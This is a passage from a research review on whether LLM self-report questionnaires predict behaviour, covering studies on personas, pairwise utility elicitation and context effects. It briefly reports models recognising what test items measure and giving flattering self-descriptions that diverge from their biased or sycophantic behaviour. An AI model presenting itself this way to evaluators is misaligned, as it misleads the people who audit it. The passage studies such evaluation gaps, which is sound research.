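In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the replies those models were likely to give ordinary users. They used the Value Portrait dataset, which has 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. For an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and had filled in short versions of the PVQ and the BFI. A reply counted as benevolent if people's ratings of it had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their benevolence scores.

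The researchers then calculated the probability that each model would give each reply word for word. A model's score for benevolence, for example, was the average log-probability of the benevolent replies. They ranked each model's ten values by these averages. The table shows how well the rankings agreed, averaged over the eight models.

| | Schwartz values | Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
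| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Two questionnaires agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the models' replies. The correlation between the 40-item PVQ and the replies was 0.72 in Qwen 2.5 72B but −0.08 in Qwen 3 30B. The Big Five correlations varied even more across models, from −0.50 to 0.90 on the long BFI, but a ranking of only five traits is a crude measure. Swapping just the first and last traits turns a correlation of 1 into −0.6.

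Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers scored the replies. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are negative, so longer replies tend to score lower. A value that appears in longer replies will then tend to rank low, whatever the model's priorities. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average per token, and the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained. But some questions have more predictable answers than others, and the replies for different values come from different sets of questions, so a value's rank may also depend on its questions. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same question would remove that problem. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the dataset would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

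Song and colleagues tested the method on human participants they had held back, and these participants preferred replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. The link was statistically clear, so the replies and the questionnaires share something that a model's profile could have reflected.

The researchers also investigated why models answer questionnaires so consistently. Seven of the models could usually tell which value or trait a questionnaire item measured, but could almost never do so for the replies. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, changing "is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variance in the models' answers on the original BFI and 24% on the rewritten one. On the PVQ the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and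 could be due to chance. Agreement with the reply profiles increased slightly after the rewriting. Models therefore seem to answer consistently partly because they recognise what an item measures, at least for the Big Five.

One study gives a more favourable impression, but it measured something else. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, Körner, Osterholz and Egloff (2026) gave seven models and 70 people questionnaires and open questions in German, about their interests, hopes and behaviour under stress. The models scored higher than the people on the questionnaires for conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Human raters who read the written answers also gave the models higher scores on every trait, especially emotional stability.

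The texts and questionnaires agree in this respect, but both are self-reports. A chatbot that writes a paragraph about staying calm under stress is repeating its questionnaire answer in prose. In Value Portrait, the models respond to somebody else's question, which is closer to how people usually use chatbots.

### Do items written for language models work better?

The link may be weak because the Big Five are the wrong traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* tested this on 25 models, using five factors derived from items about behaviors such as refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered 20 everyday prompts five times, giving 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies on the five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

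| | Self-report and human raters | Self-report and model raters | Human and model raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise in them can't explain the low figure. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness. Human and model raters agreed well on which models were cautious, but the models' self-reports didn't correlate positively with either group's ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

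Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although with only 25 models the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12). It may instead reflect how often a model adds things nobody asked for, which readers notice more than length.

Questionnaire scores for responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings from other language models, but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same models. Researchers who check a questionnaire only against language models' ratings could therefore overestimate how well it works. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between the two correlations, without correcting for the number of factors. The result needs repeating, but it is plausible because language models may well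 share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, and that idea could influence both their self-descriptions and their ratings.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 dilemmas about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side during a quarrel became a general recommendation to do so, and then a set of situations in which a user could follow or ignore that recommendation. The researchers told 25 models to recommend one course of action in free text, and another model matched each reply to one of the two options.

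The self-reports predicted the advice poorly. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. A single mismatch isn't necessarily a fault, since even a person who values caution may recommend acting quickly when that is good advice. But a model's general statement is of little use in a benchmark if it doesn't indicate what the model will recommend.

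The advice also varied surprisingly little. Even on dilemmas that divided people about evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in over 90% of repeated answers on average, and ten models from different families mostly agreed. If most models give the same advice, there is little difference between them for a questionnaire to predict.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found the same uniformity on a larger scale in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They took 3,000 situations from Reddit and had two models write possible actions for each of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models, five from the US and five from China, then chose among these actions, four at a time. For every pair of models, the rates at which the two chose each value's actions correlated at 0.99 or higher.

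The researchers also compared these choices with scores on the 40-item PVQ, and did the same with 47 people. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. This counts in the questionnaires' favour, because people don't consistently act on their stated values either. But each correlation uses only ten values. If we treat the ten as independent, the plausible range around 0.41 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8, so we can't tell from these figures whether models or people are more consistent.

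The choices may depend more on the options than on anyone's values. On average, people's choices correlated with the models' choices at 0.99. If the action written for one value usually makes more sense than the others, people and models will choose it regardless of their priorities. A low correlation with the PVQ would then be expected for both groups.

### Sexism, racism and morality tests

The practical danger of a misleading score is greatest when a low score suggests that a model is safe to use. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models an established test of sexism, one of racism and one of moral views. For each test they chose a task where the same attitude should have an effect:

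- *sexism*: writing reference letters for men and women, which the researchers searched for gender-stereotyped words
- *racism*: recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving to large US cities
- *morality*: giving advice on everyday moral dilemmas

The test scores related to each other roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47). But none of the tests predicted behaviour well. Their correlations with behaviour on the tasks were weakly positive at best, and those for sexism and racism were negative, meaning that the models with the most biased letters and housing advice tended to score lowest for prejudice. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but its letters for women contained many words about warmth and community, which earlier research has linked to worse hiring prospects.

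This is probably because the test items are blatant. One sexism item states that women seek power by getting control over men. A biased model can still reject that statement if it has learned that agreeing with it is unacceptable. A request for a reference letter contains no similar cue. Within model families, larger models tended to have lower racism scores but give more biased housing advice, which would fit this explanation if larger models are better at spotting such items.

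Jung and colleagues left one model out of the task comparison because it didn't follow the instructions. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it clearly differs from zero, so the weaker results are imprecise. Each test also had only one task, and counting stereotyped words is a narrow measure of sexism. The scores might predict other behaviour better, such as whether a model agrees with a sexist user. But a low sexism score would not have given a developer good grounds to approve a model for writing references.

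### Risk, honesty and giving in to the user

Psychologists have tasks for measuring behaviour that don't ask people about themselves. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, adapted four of them for 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- *risk-taking*: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when most cards win points but some lose them
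- *implicit bias*: the model pairs names or words for social groups with positive and negative words
- *honesty*: the model states how confident it is in a factual answer, and again when it reviews the answer
- *sycophancy*: the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion

The models also took the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, or how well someone controls their own behaviour. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

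The largest Qwen model did much better, with 82% of its links in the expected direction, and was the only model clearly above chance. If the tests were independent, at least one of 12 models would pass by luck about a quarter of the time.

Han and colleagues' design makes their negative result less decisive. They ran each model with three standard system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions, then tested whether the runs with higher trait scores also showed more of the behaviour. Most of the differences between such runs are probably random. As with Cronbach's alpha, a completely steady model would produce a correlation near zero, even if its questionnaire score described it perfectly. Trait scores also predicted little in the comparisons across models, which don't have this problem.

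### Asking about the behaviour itself

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by largely the same team, gives a different reason to doubt the earlier result. Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Psychologists wouldn't expect a general extraversion score to predict how many cards someone turns over in one risk-taking game.

Psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior holds that people's behaviour follows from their intention to do a specific thing. That intention depends on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on the theory name the exact action and situation. Respondents might say on the BFI whether they are cautious, but on one of these questionnaires they say whether they intend to flip cards carefully in this card game. In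 people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and the same four tasks. They put the questionnaire and task either in one conversation or in separate ones, and never told the model to be consistent. They tested each model under 54 conditions, which combined different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts with two opposite policies for the model to consider, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains.

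Within one conversation, the specific items correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, close to the human figure. This average excludes the implicit-bias task, on the grounds that people can't easily control such bias deliberately. Including it lowers the average to 0.25. Big Five scores correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on the other three tasks. Only three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, fewer than chance would produce.

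The original criticism was therefore partly right, because a general personality test predicts a single act poorly, and finding no link between the two doesn't prove that a model's self-reports are uninformative. But specific items lose much of what made the questionnaires attractive. An item about a card game covers only that game, whereas a Big Five score is supposed to apply to thousands of situations. A developer who already knows which behaviour matters could often test it directly.

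### Priming or a shared cause?

A model's questionnaire answers can correlate with its behaviour for at least two reasons. The first is priming: if the model says it will flip cards carefully and then plays the card game in the same conversation, its statement is still in the context and can make careful play more likely. The second is a shared cause, such as something the model learned in training that affects both its answers and its behaviour. Moving the task to a new conversation removes the priming but leaves any shared cause in place.

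The table shows the results of separating the two. The last column gives the correlation between the model's behaviour straight after the questionnaire and its behaviour in a fresh conversation under the same settings.

| | Link in one conversation | Link in separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
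| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between questionnaire scores and behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. The models' questionnaire answers were fairly similar in both set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour after the questionnaire had no relation to their behaviour without it. Filling in the questionnaire had apparently changed how readily the models gave in to the user, which made the score look like a good predictor when both were measured in one conversation.

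For honesty, most of the link remained, so priming can't be the whole explanation. But the two conversations shared a system prompt, temperature and seed. If the system prompt makes a model both report and show better-judged confidence, then the prompt causes the link, which might not hold in a product with a different prompt. The researchers also call this result provisional, because the two policies in the honesty task weren't direct opposites and one of their checks for response style wouldn't work on that task.

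For implicit bias, the more strongly a model reported intending to be unbiased, the more stereotyped its associations were. This also held in separate conversations, so a researcher could in principle use the score by reversing it. But a user who took it at face value would be misled, as with the sexism test.

The models also differed widely from these averages. Only two of the 11 had a clearly positive link overall in separate conversations: Claude 4.5 Haiku, which fell from 0.75 in the shared conversation to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Llama's rise is odd because removing the questionnaire should weaken the link or leave it unchanged. The questionnaire may have disturbed Llama's behaviour in the shared conversation, but with 11 models some surprising results are likely by chance.

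For most uses, the relevant figures are those from separate conversations, because a developer tests a model once and its users then talk to it in new conversations that don't contain the test.

### Scenarios that work on people

Questionnaire scores may fail to predict a model's behaviour on a task because the task doesn't measure the trait in anyone. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *ActTraitBench* by testing their scenarios on people first. In each scenario, the respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 rates the number and explanation together for the trait. The researchers kept the 11 scenarios in which people's behaviour correlated with their own BFI-2 answers, after three rounds of revising those that failed.

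They then measured the difference between self-report and behaviour in 14 models, squared it and averaged it over the five traits. This gap averaged 0.445 for people. It was 0.283 for GPT-4o, 0.505 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 1.8 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5. Neuroticism contributed most to the gap in several models. GLM-5's self-reported neuroticism was 1.08 on a five-point scale, almost the lowest possible score, but its behaviour scored 3.39.

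The gap mainly measures how far a model's self-description is from its average behaviour, so models with very flattering self-descriptions have the largest gaps. A small gap doesn't mean that self-reports predict behaviour. The smallest, 0.189, belonged to a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters whose scores were nearly all around the middle of the scale on both measures.

The published scores allow a direct test of whether self-reported scores predict behaviour. For each trait, the table gives the correlation between self-reported and behavioural scores across the 14 models.

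| | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 |
| Openness | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | −0.10 |
| Extraversion | −0.17 |
| Neuroticism | −0.42 |

In people, the corresponding correlations were between 0.38 and 0.56. Those figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose scenarios that had shown a link in the same participants. With 14 models, even a correlation of 0.45 isn't clearly different from zero. Conscientiousness may deserve a larger test, but there is no sign that models that score as calmer or more agreeable on the questionnaire behave that way in these scenarios.

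### When the model plays a character

Personas should be the easiest case, because a description like "very agreeable" tells the model both what to report and how to act. Serapio-García and colleagues found a strong link between questionnaire scores and the social media updates models wrote. Other tasks have given weaker results. When Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona, self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy hardly changed. That isn't obviously inconsistent, since a kind person can still keep their view on a moral dilemma. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of three models, which found that agreeableness was the main trait that promoted cooperation. Whether a persona seems to affect behaviour may depend on how closely the task matches the description.

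In ActTraitBench, personas changed models' behaviour, but less than they changed self-reports. The researchers used personas to ask for a trait level of 4 or 2, and in 12 of the 14 models the self-reports ended up closer to the target than the behaviour did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is typical. Without a persona, its published scores for both self-reports and behaviour were on average about 1.1 points from these targets. With a persona, the average distance fell to 0.31 points for self-reports and to 0.54 points, about half the original distance, for behaviour.

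Demographic personas are a harder test because the prompt doesn't name any values. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, or as someone of a certain age, education level or political leaning. They compared the resulting shifts with real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey, using a measure on which 1 means the same pattern of shifts, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern. The shifts on the 40-item PVQ scored 0.60 on average, but the shifts in the models' replies to everyday questions scored −0.03. The second score might be low partly because a persona changes a model's style so much that all the pre-written replies become unlikely, which would make any change in values harder to detect. Still, a researcher who used the PVQ to check whether a model could stand in for older or right-wing respondents would get a far more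 encouraging result than the model's replies justify.

Personas didn't restore the link between intentions and behaviour in separate conversations either. They made self-reports more consistent, but none of the nine models without a positive link gained one, and the link for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a reminder just before each decision, in which the model described its personality, decided which traits the situation involved and planned how to act accordingly. This reduced the gap between self-report and behaviour in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. But the size of the gap isn't very stable. DeepSeek V3.1 had a gap of 0.749 in the main experiment and 1.856 in the reminder experiment before the reminder was added. The reminder experiment used a single run.

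The reminder probably works as priming does, by putting the self-description into the text that the model continues. This helps a developer who wants a chatbot to stay in character, but it introduces error when someone is trying to find out how the chatbot behaves when nobody has asked it about itself.

### Which self-reports have predicted behaviour?

Questionnaire scores predict behaviour best when the items ask about one specific behaviour, in the same conversation and just before the model has the chance to show it. This is partly because the questions prime the model. When the questionnaire and the task are in separate conversations, the clearest positive result is for honesty, where self-reports correlate with behaviour at 0.53 across one model's settings and account for about 28% of the variation. Two models also kept a positive link between self-reports and behaviour across the tasks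 as a whole. Self-reported verbosity may predict how wordy a model seems to readers, but the evidence is limited.

General Big Five scores have not reliably predicted behaviour in any of these comparisons of models without personas. PVQ scores have done slightly better, with correlations of around 0.3 for both the everyday replies and the Reddit dilemmas, about as strong as the link between benevolence and donations in the Tolkien experiment. This is too weak for a developer to rely on to predict how a model will treat its users.

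## Do other ways of measuring a model's values give more stable results?

Several of the problems described so far come from the rating scale. A model that tends to give high ratings appears to value everything, and a model that recognises a personality test can choose the flattering end of each scale. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by having models choose between pairs of outcomes, by scoring their ordinary replies, or by calculating trait scores from their internal activity. All of these methods still depend on prompts that researchers write.

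### Choosing between two outcomes

In a forced pairwise choice, the model reads two options and has to answer A or B. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method to ask models which of two states of the world they would prefer. In one example, the options are saving a child from terminal illness and saving the weights of OpenAI's models from permanent deletion.

Asking a model to choose between two options avoids the need for a rating scale, which models struggle to apply consistently (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 2026). It also prevents a tendency to choose high ratings from affecting the result. A model may still favour the letter A or the first option, as some do in lottery tasks, so researchers ask each question twice, with the options swapped. That preference then helps each option once and cancels out.

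Swapping the order of the options keeps a model that always answers A from appearing to prefer one of them. But the model will then choose each option half the time, so it will look indifferent between the child and the weights when it may not have compared them.

Asking a model to choose between two options also makes it harder for the model to give answers that make it look good, as in the experiment by Okada and colleagues that paired equally flattering statements. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, although its choices over many pairs imply that it does.

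### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and collected choices from 23 models. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers asked about a selection, favouring pairs whose order was still uncertain. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

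P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose x has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6, while y has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. Then

P = Φ((1.5 − 0.5) / √(0.36 + 0.64)) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84.

The model should choose x about 84% of the time. If both spreads were twice as large and the means stayed the same, the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), or 69%.

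These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had more decisive preferences and fewer circular ones, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular. Random choices would make 25% of triples circular on average, because two of the eight possible preference patterns for three outcomes are circular.

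The researchers also tested whether the utilities had other properties expected of a rational agent. For example, a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing, and larger models came closer to this. When asked free-text questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

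Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Their results are good evidence that these models rank outcomes consistently, but consistency doesn't show what the rankings are based on. A model that always chose the longer description would also have no circular preferences. Showing that the rankings reflect values requires evidence from their content and from the models' behaviour outside the test.

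### What the stability checks covered

To check whether the utilities depended on how they asked, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions with five kinds of change:

- seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and typing errors
- different wordings of the question
- different labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue"
- preceding text about fixing a software bug

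GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's utilities correlated strongly across the versions of each change. The software text is the change most similar to the chats about chess and grammar that altered GPT-3.5's PVQ scores. When the researchers revealed more of the software text at each of ten steps, GPT-4o mini's utilities for seven sampled outcomes changed little.

Pairwise choice therefore seems to remove much of the instability caused by wording, layout and unrelated text. But GPT-4o is also more capable than the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which could explain part of the improvement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give one model both the PVQ and the pairwise questions after the same chats.

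The range of outcomes also makes a high correlation easier to achieve. If a model prefers falling poverty to an asteroid strike in both English and Korean, its rankings in the two languages already partly agree. The researchers compared their correlations with those of random utilities, which are easy to exceed when some outcomes are catastrophes and others are gifts. A harder test is whether the model also ranks outcomes of similar value consistently, and the study's most troubling findings depend on this.

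Those findings concern exchange rates, meaning how much of one thing a model would give up for another. GPT-4o, for instance, appeared to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

If the slope a is the same for both countries, ten American lives equal one Japanese life when

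a ln(10) + b(US) = b(Japan), so b(Japan) − b(US) ≈ 2.3a.

Suppose that a is 0.2 and that the combined spread of the two utilities is 1. An exchange rate of 10 then corresponds to a utility gap of 0.46 between one Japanese life and one American life, and the model would choose the Japanese life Φ(0.46) ≈ 68% of the time. If a change of context halves that gap to 0.23, the probability falls only to 59%, but the exchange rate falls to e^(0.23/0.2) ≈ 3.2. When the curve is this flat, a modest change in the choices can produce a large change in the exchange rate.

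### ChatGPT's ranking of places

Kerche and colleagues used pairwise choice to look for geographic bias. Trhlik and colleagues report that Kerche's team asked GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions comparing pairs of countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. The 311 kinds of question ranged from measurable facts to matters of taste. The model favoured the Global North and places that were Western, white and wealthy. Kerche and colleagues call this pattern the "silicon gaze" and consider it an inherent feature of generative AI.

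The results were stable by the usual checks. When questions were repeated with the options swapped, the model answered 97% of them consistently, and GPT-4o's answers differed from GPT-4o mini's by less than 3%. But swapping options tests whether the model favours an option because of where it appears, and comparing two OpenAI models gives little evidence about other companies' models. Neither check tests whether the ranking stays the same when a user asks for a piece of writing.

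### The same choice in a news article or a Reddit post

Trhlik and colleagues tested this by varying the deployment context, the larger task a model is doing when it makes a choice. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They set the task in a line before the question and, in another line after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The general pattern also held when models had to answer with a single token.

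The experiment covered five models and more than 1.2 million choices. In the first part, models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two had an objective basis, democracy and life expectancy. In the second part, the models chose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, animals, money, AI, world events and the model itself.

For the countries, the researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons (40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the objective ones). The table shows this result for each model, along with two results from the second part. The middle column gives the percentage of comparisons in which an outcome's rank changed significantly. The last column gives how far the ratio between two outcomes' utilities shifted across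 the five contexts, for the median pair of outcomes.

| | Country choices that differed | Outcome ranks that differed | Shift in utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 12% | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 17% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 29% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 18% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 33% | 3.68× |
| Average | 37% | 22% | 2.47× |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context on all three measures, and the small Llama model was the least sensitive. Capability may therefore make preferences more coherent within one context without making them more stable across contexts. Some of this pattern could be a statistical artifact, because shifts are easier to detect in a model that answers more consistently within a context. But the same two models are at the extremes in the last column, which doesn't depend on significance tests.

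Trhlik and colleagues tested whether ordinary variation could explain the results by repeating the country experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased questions and with different temperatures. Paraphrasing changed the choices significantly in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), compared with 22 of 60 (37%) for context. About 5% of comparisons should reach significance by chance, so the temperature result is consistent with no effect. Thirty comparisons are too few to measure the effect of paraphrasing precisely, but the plausible range of about 2% to 27% is still below the 37% for context.

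This supports the claim that context matters more than wording for this model's country preferences. It also explains how pairwise results could pass the earlier checks and still change here. Text about a software bug doesn't change the question that follows it, but an instruction to write a Reddit post is a reason for a different answer.

### How large are the shifts?

The share of significant results doesn't show how far the preferences moved. For the countries, a better measure is the average rank of the Global South countries minus that of the Global North countries, which can range from −7.5 to 7.5. Changing the context moved this gap by an average of 1.9 positions on the subjective questions, about an eighth of the full range, and by 0.4 on the objective ones.

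Relative to their own averages, all five models moved towards the Global South in the vlog script and towards the Global North when asked plainly. An audit that uses only plain questions therefore finds more bias towards the North than it would in most of the other contexts. The Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the South on the subjective questions, so the pattern that Kerche and colleagues found in GPT-4o mini is not common to all generative AI.

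The broad order of the 50 outcomes held across contexts. Rankings from two contexts correlated at 0.96 on average, and an outcome moved by an average of 2.5 places. Yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Both results are possible because outcomes that are far apart, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, keep their order in every context, while outcomes that are close together, such as saving a life in one region and saving a life in another, can easily swap.

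The average correlation within the human-life category was 0.88. Trhlik and colleagues see this as a sign that context matters most where there is little objective basis for an answer, including the decisions of most concern for safety. The crowding of similar outcomes could produce the same drop. In the earlier formula r = V / (V + N), a correlation of 0.96 means that N is about 0.04 when V is 1. If the human-life outcomes have a third of the overall variance and context disturbs them no more than it does the others, then

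r = 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.04) ≈ 0.89.

The lower correlation is therefore weak evidence that models are especially unsure about human life. The practical problem remains, because safety findings often depend on the order of outcomes that are close together. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety evaluation that used only the plain question would have missed this.

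The exchange rates changed more than the ranks, as we would expect from the logarithmic curve, but Trhlik and colleagues define them differently. They set the utility of "no change" to 0 and divide one outcome's mean utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, while two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The ratio also becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to 0. In Mistral Small 4, one pair in 20 shifted by a factor of more than 155, probably more because of this instability than because the model's choices changed dramatically.

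Comparisons are steadier when the denominator is a large sum of money, though the ratio of the utility of a human-life outcome to that of $1 million or $100 million still varied by a factor of about 1.9 across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues describe this as the monetary value of a life nearly doubling, but the figure is a ratio of utilities, not dollars, and the change in dollars could be much larger. For example, if utility rises with the logarithm of money and is 0 at $1, doubling the utility means squaring the sum, so $1,000 becomes $1 million.

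Changing the context may also partly change the model's role. In the vlog script, the model has to speak as the user who will deliver it, and in a Reddit post it may choose whatever it expects such a post to argue. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user wants. They argue that their conclusion about context holds either way. For an audit that is right, because a newspaper that wants to know whether a model's articles favour rich countries needs results from articles, whatever the cause.

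The plain question is one of the five contexts, not an average of them. It produced formal, essay-like reasoning with more hedging than any other context, and its rankings of the 50 outcomes were the second most distinctive, after Reddit's. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially with who was asking and how, though the test covered only a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

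### Scoring the style of replies

Another approach is to give the model ordinary tasks and score how it writes, rather than build a profile from the probabilities of ready-made replies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for such comparisons, gives the example of several models that all explained the abbreviation HTTP correctly, and so would have scored the same on a test of factual knowledge, but wrote in different styles. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT used more bold type and emojis than the version OpenAI sold to developers, and a Gemini model wrote more.

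AA-PersonalityBench uses this idea to compare current models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as a measure of how models communicate, not of whether they are correct. A judge, which the description doesn't name, rates 30 personality traits, and these ratings are combined into eight indexes. The benchmark also measures 21 characteristics of communication. Its prompts are private, which makes it harder for models to learn them in training, but outsiders can't check whether the prompts resemble their own use.

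A benchmark of this kind avoids self-report, so a model can't raise its score by describing itself favourably. But it measures communication style, which is only loosely related to values. A blunt model may give more considerate advice than a warm one, and the scores would not show this.

The judge can also introduce error. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used a language model to grade 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models on 809 measures, or six conversations per measure for each model. When human experts reviewed a sample, the majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, or 0.667 after correcting for chance agreement. A judge that errs in one case out of six can still separate models that differ widely, but not ones that are close together. If it also favours a certain style, running more conversations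 won't remove that error.

Scoring replies doesn't remove the effect of context either. In ImpactBench, the models' rankings changed with the benchmark, the age group of the simulated users, and the weight given to each measure. In an exploratory experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each on 100 topics in their five contexts, and scored the texts for the Big Five traits and six basic emotions. For every trait, the models' ranking differed between at least some of the contexts. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.66 on a scale where 1 means identical order, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts.

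However, the median difference behind these rankings was only 0.3 percentage points. When models are that close, small changes in their scores can reorder the whole table without making any model write noticeably differently. The low correlation therefore exaggerates the changes, whereas the high correlation for the 50 outcomes hid local ones. A developer choosing between the nine models could reasonably ignore the rankings.

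Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, also found similar personalities in leading models from different developers, and suggest that the developers have tacitly settled on the same idea of a good assistant. If the models are that similar, a style benchmark would have the same trouble ranking them that the Big Five inventories have.

### Reading a trait from activations

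As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each layer. If these contain a lasting trait, researchers might be able to measure it without relying on the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found some support for this. They trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from the activations it produced, and in larger models these worked nearly as well as the utilities fitted to the choices. But the predictors were trained on the same choices, so they show that the activations carry information about the model's answers without providing a separate measurement of its values.

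Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned activations into Big Five scores. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it, to avoid it, or to answer neutrally, and averaged the activations over many responses. The averages for showing and avoiding the trait define the two ends of a line. The method finds where the neutral average falls along that line, as a fraction c between 0 and 1:

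c = (neutral − low) · (high − low) / |high − low|².

Here "high" and "low" are the average activations when the model shows or avoids the trait, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A separate AI judge scores the responses at both ends from 0 to 100, and the neutral score is

score = low score + c × (high score − low score).

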